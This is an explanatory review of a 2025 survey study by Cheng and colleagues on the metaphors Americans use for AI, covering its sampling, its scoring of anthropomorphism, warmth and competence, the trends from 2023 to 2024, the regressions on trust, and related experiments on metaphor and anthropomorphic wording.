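# "From Tools to Thieves": Myra Cheng and coauthors on the metaphors Americans use for AI

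## What did the researchers ask, whom did they ask, and what did people answer?

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how people in the United States picture artificial intelligence (AI) by asking them for metaphors. Between May 2023 and August 2024, nearly 13,000 people took a survey that asked them to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". The researchers sorted the answers into 20 groups, including "tool", "brain", "god" and "thief". They also used language models (programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text) to score the wording of each answer, tracked the scores month by month, and compared them with how much people trusted AI.

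Myra Cheng, Angela Y. Lee and Jeffrey Hancock worked at Stanford University. Kristina Rapuano, Kate Niederhoffer and Alex Liebscher worked at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. Cheng and Lee contributed equally. BetterUp's institutional review board, which vets research on human subjects, approved the survey. The six put a first version online in January 2025 and presented the paper that June in Athens, at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT. After peer review, FAccT (2025) accepted 218 of 812 submissions.

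### Why ask for a metaphor?

Cheng and colleagues argue that a metaphor captures more of how people see AI than a rating scale does. Two people asked whether they trust AI can both answer "somewhat" while one is thinking of a willing but sloppy assistant and the other of a genie who grants wishes too literally. The researchers also argue that people who know little about the technology can still supply a metaphor, such as comparing a chatbot to a dog.

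This rests on an older claim from linguistics that metaphors shape how people think and act as well as how they talk. In the standard example, from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, people who speak of arguments as battles tend to behave like combatants. Other speakers brought it up at a September 2025 workshop in Barcelona where Cheng presented the study. According to AIhub's *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025), Cheng said in her talk that new technologies have often acquired a stock image (trains were "iron horses", the internet became a "web") and that AI does not yet have one.

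People asked to fill in a blank may write the first thing that comes to mind. Someone might answer "a library" one week and "a calculator" the next. The study can't rule this out, because it surveyed a new sample each month and did not follow the same people over time. Cheng and colleagues suggest doing so in future work.

The researchers mainly wanted to learn from the metaphors how human, warm and competent people take AI to be. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human qualities to something that isn't human, as "AI is like a teacher" does but "AI is like a hammer" doesn't. *Warmth* is how friendly, kind and well-meaning someone or something seems, and *competence* is how capable and intelligent they seem. Psychologists have long used warmth and competence to describe how people judge each other, and have since applied them to robots and other machines. The paper calls all three *implicit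 perceptions*. They are implicit because nobody in the survey was rating AI as warm or human-like; the researchers inferred it from the wording.

### The questions

Before answering the attitude questions, respondents completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___", so each metaphor was supposed to include a reason. The reasons matter because a metaphor like "dog" is ambiguous on its own. Different respondents meant a dog that learns tricks, one that wants to please, and one that might suddenly bite.

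Some people didn't keep to the format. The published answers include the single word "Genie", "It grinds my gears", and "taking over jobs", which is hardly a metaphor. People also had different kinds of AI in mind. One wished for something like Alexa for the house, another thought of the robots that fill orders at Amazon, and another mentioned Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

People then answered two sets of rating questions. For *trust*, they rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that AI will produce accurate output, that it will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. The trust score is the average of the three ratings.

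*Willingness to adopt* is the average of five items, each from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing). They asked how willing people were to

- rely on information from AI,
- depend on decisions that AI makes,
- share relevant information about themselves so that AI can do tasks for them,
- let AI use their data,
- share their feelings with AI.

Someone who uses a chatbot all day for spreadsheets but would never confide in it or let it make a decision would score in the middle of this adoption scale. The survey also asked how often people used AI chatbots, but not about AI in search engines or text completion.

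Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a metaphor before asking about trust may have influenced the answers. Someone who has just typed that AI is a thief has been reminded of a reason to distrust it, and may want to answer the trust questions consistently. That would make metaphors and trust look more closely linked than they are in ordinary life. The researchers don't think this undermines their findings, but reversing the order for half the sample would have shown how large the effect was.

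### From 12,933 people to 11,790 metaphors

The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They dropped nine for giving an invalid age (under 18 or over 100, for instance) and 21 for finishing implausibly fast, which left 12,903.

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to detect whether participants had used AI to write their answers, so they gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, variations of their own prompt and collected 100 responses. They then converted every response, ChatGPT's and the participants', into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used the model all-mpnet-base-v2, which gives each text 768 numbers.

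You can think of such a list as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. To compare two texts, the researchers took the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers removed any participant's metaphor that scored above 0.85 against any of the 100 ChatGPT responses. They chose 0.85 by reading pairs of answers at various levels of similarity and judging where the pairs became too close. This removed 276 answers, about 2% of the total.

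The test is sensible, but it measures only how closely an answer resembles ChatGPT's. It can exclude a real person's answer that happens to use one of ChatGPT's favourite comparisons, and keep a chatbot's answer that is more unusual. One answer that was kept likens AI to "A vast, intricate library where every book is constantly being written and revised" and continues in this style for several balanced sentences. A chatbot may have written it, though it could also be a person's work.

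About 11,790 metaphors went into the analysis, but subtracting 276 from 12,903 gives 12,627, which is 837 more. The difference probably comes from July 2023. Cheng and colleagues write that they could not collect data that month, and their charts omit it. Yet their appendix lists 846 respondents for July, with their ages and education, and the monthly figures add up to 12,903 only if July is included. It seems that some kind of survey ran in July, and that its answers are missing from the analysis although its respondents are included in the description of the sample. The trends over time therefore rest on twelve months of data: May and June 2023, August 2023 to April 2024, and August 2024, with between 878 and 1,182 respondents in each.

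### Sorting the answers into 20 groups

The researchers first used software to group the 11,790 metaphors. They started with the embeddings, in which answers about encyclopedias should lie near answers about libraries, and ran a clustering program to find groups of nearby answers. HDBSCAN, the clustering method they cite, treats regions crowded with points as clusters and leaves out stragglers as "outliers". This stage produced 50 clusters.

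Next the researchers read the clusters and merged those that seemed to express the same idea, until they had 20 groups, which they call the *dominant metaphors*. Then they reassigned outliers to these groups. The 20 groups hold 10,629 answers, and about 1,160, roughly one in ten, ended up in no group.

| Dominant metaphor | What people compared AI to | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | calculators, engines, hammers | 10% | 1,233 |
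| Brain | a brain that thinks and reasons | 10% | 1,187 |
| Search engine | Google, a guide to a huge database | 9% | 1,029 |
| Assistant | a personal assistant, an employee, a maid | 8% | 941 |
| Robot | robots, sometimes from films | 8% | 886 |
| Computer | powerful computers and software | 7% | 858 |
| Library | libraries, librarians, encyclopedias | 5% | 610 |
| Future shaper | the light bulb, smartphones, a runaway train | 5% | 581 |
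| Genie | genies, wizards, fortune tellers | 4% | 498 |
| Mirror | mirrors, mimics, echo chambers | 4% | 419 |
| Child | toddlers, children with good memories | 4% | 419 |
| Synthesizer | painting, quilting, moulding clay | 3% | 411 |
| Teacher | professors, coaches, mentors | 3% | 356 |
| Friend | friends, clever or unreliable | 2% | 286 |
| Lifeform | trees, flowers, a river | 2% | 229 |
| Animal | dogs, parrots, a tame wolf | 2% | 210 |
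| Unexplored realm | the ocean, jungles, outer space | 2% | 200 |
| God | an all-knowing deity | 1% | 141 |
| Folklore | fairy godmothers, ghosts, a golem | 1% | 78 |
| Thief | plagiarists, grave robbers, job stealers | 0.5% | 57 |

The shares are percentages of all the metaphors analysed, including those in no group. "Tool", "brain" and "search engine" together make up less than 30%, which fits Cheng's remark that AI has no settled image. (AIhub reported "thief" as one of the most common metaphors, at about 10%. That was a slip: only 57 people gave such an answer.)

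Some answers are sharper than the labels suggest. One person called AI "a friend you never had, but maybe never wanted". Another wrote "Like a turtle trying to run like a rabbit", and another "Shoddy thief". Many are kinder, such as "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer".

The ranking deserves little weight because it depends on a choice about how finely to group the answers. "Tool" comes first partly because calculators, car engines and Swiss Army knives all went into one group, while genies, gods and fairy godmothers went into three. Two mergers, neither obviously wrong, would change the order. Combining the supernatural beings would make a group of 717 answers, ahead of "library". Combining assistants, teachers and friends, as people who help you, would make a group of 1,583, well ahead of "tool".

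The boundaries between groups are also imprecise. An answer calling AI "almost like a substitute teacher" is grouped under "computer", and one comparing it to an amateur writer is under "mirror". This is normal when a machine sorts short texts, and it does little harm to the big groups, but it could matter more for a group of 57.

### How national is the sample?

Cheng and colleagues describe their respondents as a nationally representative US sample, but their appendix makes this hard to accept in the sense most readers would understand it.

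The sample was fairly evenly split by gender, with 52.3% women, 46% men and 1.8% non-binary respondents, but college graduates were overrepresented. At least a bachelor's degree was held by 67.6% of respondents, compared with 40.1% of women and 37.1% of men among all Americans aged 25 and over in 2024 (Census Bureau, 2025). The share for men and women together was 39.7% in 2025, calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics counts. The true gap is probably a bit wider than these figures show, because the sample also includes people aged 18 to 24, many of whom haven't had time to finish a degree.

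The sample is even less representative by age. The monthly breakdown implies that about 200 of the 12,903 respondents, or 1.6%, were 65 or older, and only four of them seem to have been surveyed in September 2023. Figures in the Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) put the number of Americans in that age group at 64.6 million in July 2025, about 24% of all adults. A sample of this size with the same share would have included about 3,100.

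Weighting answers is a standard way to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Cheng and colleagues checked their sample with a form of weighting called *raking*, which gives each respondent a weight, adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on sex, then on age, then on education, and repeats the cycle until all of them match at once. They drew the population targets from nine datasets and updated them from a Pew Research Center profile of the 2020 electorate, which is not quite the same as the adult population. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the percentages, trends and regressions in the paper use the weights.

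It would be good to know, although weighting could correct the sample only partly. To bring people over 65 up to their proper share, each of the 200 would have to count as about fifteen people, so a few odd answers could swing the result. Retired people who take paid surveys online also probably feel differently about computers than other retired people do, and weighting can't correct for that.

The study has a large sample of mostly younger, mostly college-educated people who are comfortable online. The sample seems good enough for learning what sorts of metaphors people use, but it isn't good enough for estimating national percentages. Cheng and colleagues write that the 57 "thief" answers represent "millions" of Americans, but half a percent of roughly 270 million adults is about 1.3 million, and even this assumes that the sample is representative of the country.

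The mix of respondents also changed. From May 2023 to February 2024, the share who were white fell from 73.8% to 56.2%, and the share who were women rose from 49.3% to 57.5%. If these groups tend to describe AI differently, the average metaphor can shift from month to month even if nobody changes their mind.

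## How were the metaphors scored, and what changed between 2023 and 2024?

Cheng and colleagues used one method to score human-likeness and another for warmth and competence, then averaged the scores for each month.

### Does "he" fit the gap, or "it"?

For human-likeness they adapted a measure that Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *AnthroScore*. It relies on a habit of English speakers, who call people "he" or "she" and things "it". The program blanks out the word "AI" in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap. (The model, RoBERTa, learned by predicting missing words in a large body of text.) The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

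$$A=\ln\frac{P(\text{he})+P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

A score of 0 means the human pronouns together are exactly as likely as "it". A score of 1 means they are about 2.7 times as likely as "it", and a score of -1 means the reverse.

To use invented probabilities, if the model gives "he" 0.30, "she" 0.25 and "it" 0.05 for "AI is a teacher", the ratio is 0.55/0.05 = 11 and the score is about 2.4. If the model gives the same words 0.006, 0.004 and 0.50 for "AI is a library", the ratio is 0.02 and the score is about -3.9. Cheng and colleagues counted every metaphor with a score above 0 as human-like, which includes only the teacher in this example.

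When respondents typed only a noun, such as "Genie", the program added "AI is" in front. "From Tools to Thieves" doesn't explain what happened to answers that didn't mention AI and weren't noun phrases. "Taking people's jobs" looks like one of them.

To check the score against human judgment, two of the 2024 paper's authors read 400 sentences, mostly dense academic prose, without seeing the scores. They marked whether each sentence implied that the blanked-out thing could feel, act or think. On the 300 sentences drawn at random, they agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussing their disagreements and marking the sentences again, they reached 0.87. The sentences they judged human-like were more likely to have above-average scores.

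That supports using AnthroScore to rank sentences, but not using 0 as the cutoff. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues split each set at its own average, which was -3.28 for the random sentences and 1.32 for a second set chosen to include more extreme scores. They also warn that the method may need more validation in other contexts, and survey answers are very different from research abstracts. "From Tools to Thieves" reports no comparison between its scores and human ratings of the same metaphors. Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) have since published *AnthroSet*, a set of test examples for programs that detect anthropomorphic language, but it also concerns AI research.

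The pronoun test also depends on how a sentence is phrased rather than on what its writer believes. In her lecture slides *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, Cheng gives a score of 1.9 to a sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think" and make things up. The writer denies that the models have minds, but "he" or "she" comes out nearly seven times as likely as "it" because usually people are the ones who make things up. By contrast, "Our approach delivers forecast improvements over a competitive benchmark" scores -5.5.

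The "animal" group scores as one of the more human-like, presumably because people call their dogs "he" and "she". So the score measures whether AI sounds alive more than whether it sounds human.

The respondent's own pronouns probably affect the score too. If someone writes that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer," the "it" stays in the sentence and makes "it" a more likely choice for the gap. Darwin's "he" also stays in place in a passage about tortoises, a worked example from the 2024 paper.

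### Warm words minus cold words

For warmth and competence, Cheng and colleagues went back to the embeddings they had used to sort the answers. They took existing word lists, 6,180 words in all, that psychologists had linked to high or low warmth and competence. They averaged the embeddings of the warm words, averaged those of the cold words, and subtracted the second average from the first:

$$A_{\text{warmth}}=\overline{e}_{\text{warm}}-\overline{e}_{\text{cold}}$$

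The result is a *semantic axis*, an arrow that runs from cold towards warm. A metaphor's warmth is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and this axis, which ranges from -1 to 1. Competence is scored the same way, with a different set of words.

An invented example with two numbers instead of 768 shows the arithmetic. If the warm words average (0.5, 0.3) and the cold words average (0.1, 0.6), the axis is the first minus the second, or (0.4, -0.3). A metaphor at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.28 with the axis, which is mildly warm. A metaphor at (0.6, 0.8) is at right angles to the axis, so it scores 0.

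Some of the scores are sensible. The method rated "a wise old friend" who gives helpful advice as warm and competent, and a detective who gathers clues to solve a problem as competent but cold. It also gave sensible scores to a few answers that a simple count of nice words would get wrong, such as the "forever friend" who "cant get up and leave", which it rated as cold and incompetent.

Other scores are plainly wrong. "It grinds my gears", an idiom for being annoyed, and "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm. An answer describing AI as a computer that predicts the next word and "has no understanding" also scored on the warm side, and "a robot that can learn over time" scored as both warm and competent.

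Errors like these matter less for an average over a thousand people if some scores are too high and others too low, but more if a common type of answer gets the wrong score every time. The published examples aren't enough to tell which is the case. Finding out would take human ratings of a few hundred metaphors.

### Do Americans see AI as warm?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Americans generally view AI as warm and competent. The monthly averages for warmth are roughly 0.1 on a scale from -1 to 1, so the conclusion about warmth depends heavily on whether 0 is really neutral.

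A text scores 0 when it is equally similar to the average warm word and the average cold word, but an emotionally neutral sentence may not score 0. The warm and cold lists may differ in other ways, such as how formal the words are, and then the score will reflect those differences too. People explaining how a useful thing works may also write in a style that raises the warmth score, whatever the thing is.

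The paper doesn't compare the score of 0.1 with scores for metaphors about other things. The score is larger than you'd expect from two random directions in 768 dimensions, whose cosine is usually within a few hundredths of 0, but English sentences don't point in random directions, so other metaphors would be a better comparison. If the same people had completed "A dishwasher is like ___ because ___" and also averaged 0.1, their score for AI wouldn't show that Americans feel warmly about AI in particular.

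Average warmth is positive for 19 of the 20 groups, including "computer" and "search engine", and negative only for "thief". Average competence is positive for all 20. The researchers explain this by saying that people dwell on the good side of their comparison. Those who call AI a child describe how it learns, and those who call it an unexplored realm write about discovery. That may well be right, but the scores also give some reason to suspect that the zero point is too low.

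The order of the groups is easier to believe. "Friend", "god", "teacher" and "assistant" are among the warmest, while "tool" and "search engine" are lower. Groups that score higher on human-likeness also tend to score higher on warmth, with a correlation of 0.45 across the 20 groups. (A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) With only 20 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so this one only just passes.

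The correlation between human-likeness and warmth is much weaker across individual answers, at 0.17, so human-likeness accounts for only about 3% of the variation in warmth. The group correlation is stronger because averaging within groups removes most of the differences between people. Human-likeness has almost no relationship with competence (-0.07 across individual answers).

### What rose and what fell

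Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Lazzaro (2025), in *People increasingly view chatbots as if they were friends*, reported the 34% rise as a jump in the rate of metaphors such as "friend" and "teacher".

These are relative changes. If 20 in every 100 metaphors had been human-like at the start (an invented figure), a 34% rise would take that to about 27, not to 54. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers compared the first month with the last or used the two ends of a fitted line. If they compared the two months, one unusual month could change the figure a lot.

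The 41% rise in warmth is harder to interpret, because a percentage change is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero. A temperature rise from 10 to 14 degrees Celsius is a 40% increase in Celsius but a 14% increase in Fahrenheit. If average warmth ended at 0.10, a 41% rise means it began at about 0.07, a change of 0.03 on a scale two units long. If the neutral point were really at 0.05, the same change would be a rise of about 150%. The fall in competence has the same problem.

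The correlations with time are 0.80 for human-likeness, 0.62 for warmth and -0.60 for competence. Each measures how closely twelve monthly averages follow a straight line. It doesn't measure how steep the line is or an effect on individuals, since each month had a new sample and the answers within any month varied enormously. With twelve points, a correlation has to pass about 0.58 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, which human-likeness does easily and warmth and competence only just do.

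The cut at 0 is open to doubt, but the rise in human-likeness doesn't depend on it. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with the raw AnthroScore, the correlation was still 0.69.

Ten of the groups changed significantly, according to the text of the paper:

| Dominant metaphor | Direction | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | up | 0.75 |
| Friend | up | 0.75 |
| Robot | up | 0.70 |
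| God | up | 0.64 |
| Assistant | up | 0.60 |
| Child | up | 0.60 |
| Search engine | down | -0.63 |
| Mirror | down | -0.70 |
| Synthesizer | down | -0.91 |
| Computer | down | -0.92 |

Ten of the twenty tests were significant at the 5% level, whereas about one would be expected by chance if nothing had been changing. The direction was also fairly consistent. Comparisons to people and other beings went up and comparisons to machines went down, though "robot" was a partial exception.

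The paper's table of the 20 groups doesn't quite match its text. The table gives "mirror" a positive correlation of 0.69, which would make it a rising metaphor, so a minus sign is probably missing. It also lists "library" at 0.62 and significant, but "library" isn't among the six rising groups in the text. That figure may be missing a minus sign too.

The table lists "tool" at 0.91 and marks it as not significant, but a value that high would have to be significant with twelve points. A misplaced decimal point (0.091) would explain the discrepancy. It matters because "tool" is the largest group and one of the least human metaphors. If 0.91 were correct, "tool" would have risen more steadily than any other metaphor, and the conclusion that the public is moving from seeing AI as a machine to seeing it as a companion would need revising.

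### Did people come to think AI less competent?

Lazzaro took the 8% fall to mean that people were losing confidence in chatbots' abilities, and connected it with well-known blunders such as Google's AI advising someone to put glue on pizza. The data support another explanation, a change in which metaphors people chose. "Computer", "synthesizer" and "search engine" are three of the four groups with the highest competence scores, and all three shrank. If fewer people compare AI to a computer and more compare it to a friend, the average competence score will drop even if everyone thinks AI is as capable as before.

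Monthly results for the survey's direct question about accuracy would be better evidence on this point than the wording of metaphors, but the paper doesn't give them.

Cheng and colleagues link the overall shift to events such as the spread of AI assistants and the release of models like OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Angela Lee told Lazzaro that people were starting to see AI less as a powerful computer and more as a friendly, helpful assistant. Companies were also selling their chatbots as "assistants", so some respondents may have been repeating the companies' term, and the study can't separate that from a change in how people saw AI.

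It can't date the change precisely either. The last point, August 2024, comes four months after the one before it, which gives it an unusually strong effect on the fitted line. If the researchers measured time in calendar months, this point accounts for about a third of the total squared distance of the dates from their average. Refitting the line without it would have been a useful check.

### Could a changing sample explain the rise?

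The changing mix of respondents might account for some of the trend. By August 2024, 62.8% of the sample was white, 11 percentage points lower than in May 2023. Non-white respondents gave more human-like metaphors on average, so this change would tend to make the sample's metaphors more human-like.

The change in the sample's racial makeup is unlikely to explain the full increase. Suppose human-like metaphors were 10 percentage points more common among non-white respondents. If 11 in every 100 respondents were non-white instead of white, the overall share would rise by about 1 point. If the starting share were 20%, the reported increase would be nearly 7 points. The two groups would have to differ by about 62 points to produce all of it. Even in February 2024, when the white share was at its lowest, a 10-point difference would have added less than 2 points.

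The sample's gender mix explains even less of the change. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men, but their share of the sample was only 3 percentage points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023.

The monthly breakdown doesn't cover every difference between the 2023 and 2024 participants. People taking paid surveys in 2024 may, for example, have used chatbots more or answered more surveys about AI than those in 2023. Part of that difference would reflect a real change in the country, and part would be specific to the survey website. A regression of human-likeness on month that also included age, gender, race and frequency of AI use would help to separate the two. Cheng and colleagues report no such analysis for the metaphors, but they have published their data and code, so other researchers could run it.

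## Do people with warmer metaphors trust AI more, and does the metaphor cause the trust?

People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent tended to trust it more and to be more willing to use it. Cheng and colleagues measured the link with a regression, which predicts a person's trust score from several other numbers and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction.

They built the model in three steps. They started with age, gender, race, the month of the survey and the person's use of AI, then added the dominant metaphor, and finally added the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence. After each step they calculated the explained variance, the share of the differences between people that the model accounts for.

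| Predictors in the model | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, month and AI use | 12% | 10% |
| The same, plus dominant metaphors | 15% | 13% |
| The same, plus implicit perceptions | 21% | 18% |

The metaphors and perceptions together add about 0.09 to the explained variance for trust and 0.08 for adoption. In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues credit them with the full 0.21 and 0.18, which are totals for the whole model. More than half of each total comes from the first step, demographics and use. Later in the paper, they describe the gain as 75% and 80% more variance than demographics and use explain alone. That's correct, since 0.09 is 75% of 0.12, but it sounds much larger than nine percentage points.

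The 0.09 may slightly understate how much the metaphors explain. People who use AI a lot probably also describe it more warmly, and a stepwise calculation attributes any such overlap to the variables entered first. The metaphors and perceptions would probably have explained more than 9% of the variance in trust if they had been entered first, though still no more than 21%.

### What the coefficients mean

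Each predictor in the full model has a coefficient, which is the predicted change in the trust or adoption score when that predictor goes from 0 to 1 and the other predictors stay the same.

| Predictor | Trust (scale 1–5) | Willingness to adopt (scale 1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | 1.54 | 2.71 |
| Warmth | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| Competence | 1.23 | 1.72 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| "God" | 0.16 | 0.40 |
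| "Brain" | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| "Friend" | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| "Tool" | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| "Assistant" | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| "Genie" | -0.02 (n.s.) | -0.15 |
| "Teacher" | -0.04 (n.s.) | -0.02 (n.s.) |
| "Thief" | -0.60 | -0.69 |

(Here "n.s." means not statistically significant.)

Cheng and colleagues rescaled every predictor to run from 0 to 1. For warmth, 0 is the coldest metaphor in the sample and 1 is the warmest, so 1.26 is the difference in trust between two extremes that hardly anyone occupies. Someone whose metaphor is warmer by a fifth of that range would score about 0.25 points higher on trust. Before rescaling, individual warmth scores run from roughly -0.2 to 0.4, so the rise of about 0.03 in average warmth during the study corresponds to about 0.06 points of trust.

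Unlike warmth, a dominant metaphor is something a person either gave or didn't. The -0.60 for "thief" compares the 57 people who gave such an answer with otherwise similar people whose answers fitted no group. The comparison may also include people who answered "animal", because the published table leaves that group out. The 1.26 for warmth and the -0.60 for "thief" therefore don't show that warmth matters twice as much as thinking of AI as a thief.

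Anthropomorphism has a much smaller coefficient than warmth or competence, which weakens the case that human-like metaphors are what make people trust AI. A human-like metaphor can be a kind professor or a thief, and the regression suggests that its warmth and competence matter more than how human it is.

In a regression with only the dominant metaphors, "friend", "assistant" and "teacher" all predict higher trust and adoption. Their coefficients fall to almost zero in the full model, which also includes warmth and competence. In that model, the coefficient for "friend" compares people who called AI a friend with people whose metaphors implied as much warmth and competence, and the two groups barely differ in trust or adoption.

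Cheng and colleagues say that warmth and competence appear to "mediate" these effects, which would mean that thinking of AI as a friend raises trust by making AI seem warm. The regression can't establish that sequence. The metaphor group and the warmth score both come from the same sentence, so they would overlap even if the metaphor had no effect on trust.

### Which came first?

Someone who likes AI will probably describe it kindly and also say that they trust it. In that case both answers express the same attitude, and changing the metaphor wouldn't change the trust. This is more likely because one of the survey's trust questions asks whether AI produces accurate output, and a person who has just compared AI to a professor who always has the answer has largely answered that question already.

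Experience with AI could also produce both the warmer metaphors and the trust. Someone whom a chatbot has helped with a tax return may see AI more warmly and trust it more. The regression includes only a crude measure of AI use. Cheng and colleagues call it frequency of use, but they asked which of eight names people had heard of or used, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Anthropic (a company, not a product). Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every day but uses nothing else could score lower than someone who once tried four different programs. Some of the link between warm metaphors and trust may therefore come from use that the measure missed.

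The order of the questions, with the metaphor first, may have strengthened the link as well.

The researchers acknowledge that surveying different people once each "precludes us from drawing causal inferences" about how metaphors affect behaviour. They are less careful in their discussion, where they describe warm and human-like perceptions as ones that "facilitate trust and adoption" and warn designers that figurative language may affect how people behave towards AI. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers give people metaphors at random and measure the effects.

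### Can a metaphor change someone's mind?

Cheng and colleagues cite a well-known set of experiments about crime as evidence that metaphors can have such effects. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal virus or a literal wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Other participants read a short text that described rising crime in a fictional city as either a virus or a beast. Both groups tended to favour enforcement, such as more policing, but the tendency was stronger among those who had read "beast".

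Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that nobody had tried the text without a metaphor. They added a version that called crime a "problem" and ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, so they made the fourth large enough.

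Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted since the original work. They ran two new experiments with updated materials and again found that the metaphors influenced people's reasoning.

So the crime experiments support the modest claim that a metaphor can sometimes influence a judgment. Cheng and colleagues describe the original result without mentioning the dispute.

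### Does describing AI as competent make people want to use it?

The experiment that bears most directly on the survey predates ChatGPT. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues told 260 people that a chatbot would help them plan a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, but a hidden person typed the replies. Only the metaphor that introduced the chatbot varied, and the person typing didn't know which one the participant had seen. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the researchers, later worked on the metaphor survey.

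They chose metaphors that other people had rated for warmth and competence, such as a toddler (warm but not competent) and a shrewd executive (competent but cold). Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), an account by one of the team, gives "trained like a professional" as another high-competence description.

After using the chatbot, people who had been given a low-competence metaphor for it found it more usable and were more willing to adopt it than people given a high-competence one. Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that people judged the conversation against what they'd been led to expect, so a helpful chatbot was a pleasant surprise if it had been described as a toddler. But people who expected a warm chatbot talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it.

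In a further study, people who had not yet used any of the systems preferred to try the ones described with competent and warm metaphors. A company that advertises its AI as a genius may therefore attract more customers but also disappoint more of them.

The competence result is the opposite of what you'd predict from the survey, where people whose metaphors implied more competence were more willing to adopt AI. Both results can be true. Survey respondents chose their own metaphors, often after using AI, so "it's like a brilliant professor" may be a report of good experiences. In the experiment, participants saw the metaphor first and judged the chatbot against it. So a metaphor that predicts trust in a survey may not produce trust when someone else supplies it.

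Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, changed the chatbot's behaviour instead of its description. They instructed a version of Google's Gemini to act with low, medium or high warmth and competence, and had 58 people, mostly young adults, talk to every combination. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, but competence had no detectable effect on those ratings.

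In the survey, by contrast, warmth and competence had almost the same coefficient for trust. The scales are too different for an exact comparison, but one plausible reason for the difference is that people who already like AI write warm metaphors. Kadambi and colleagues removed that influence by setting the chatbot's warmth themselves. Their result also suggests that people sensibly trust a chatbot less when it is less competent.

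### Does human-like wording matter?

Much of the worry about metaphors concerns language that makes AI sound human. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested the effect of such language on 954 people with short advertisements for invented products. Participants chose between two products of the same kind, such as two legal advisers or two shopping assistants. One description used human-like language, for instance that the system "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided it. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions to the products.

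When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people picked the one described in human-like language in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%) across both rounds of the experiment, which is not distinguishable from chance. They did prefer the human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but in the first round they preferred the plain descriptions of drones. Some participants said they had picked the product that would do less damage if it failed, so the task is a rather insensitive test of wording.

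Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer and more realistic texts. Their 815 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

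The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the explanations using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. They didn't ask about trust in general, but they did ask whether people would prefer an AI doctor or teacher to a human one, which is close to willingness to adopt AI, and the wording didn't change the answers.

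Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a much worse view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. So one reading session can change opinions if the text is alarming enough. These readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading.

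If human-like wording had a large immediate effect on trust, it would probably have shown up in these two experiments. Neither rules out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading that chatbots think and feel. A single session also adds little to the human-like language about AI that people already see.

### Should people call AI a "tool"?

Cheng and colleagues recommend thinking of AI as a "tool" rather than a "genie" or "god". They worry that warm, human-like metaphors for AI lead people to rely on it too much, and they consider "tool" more accurate.

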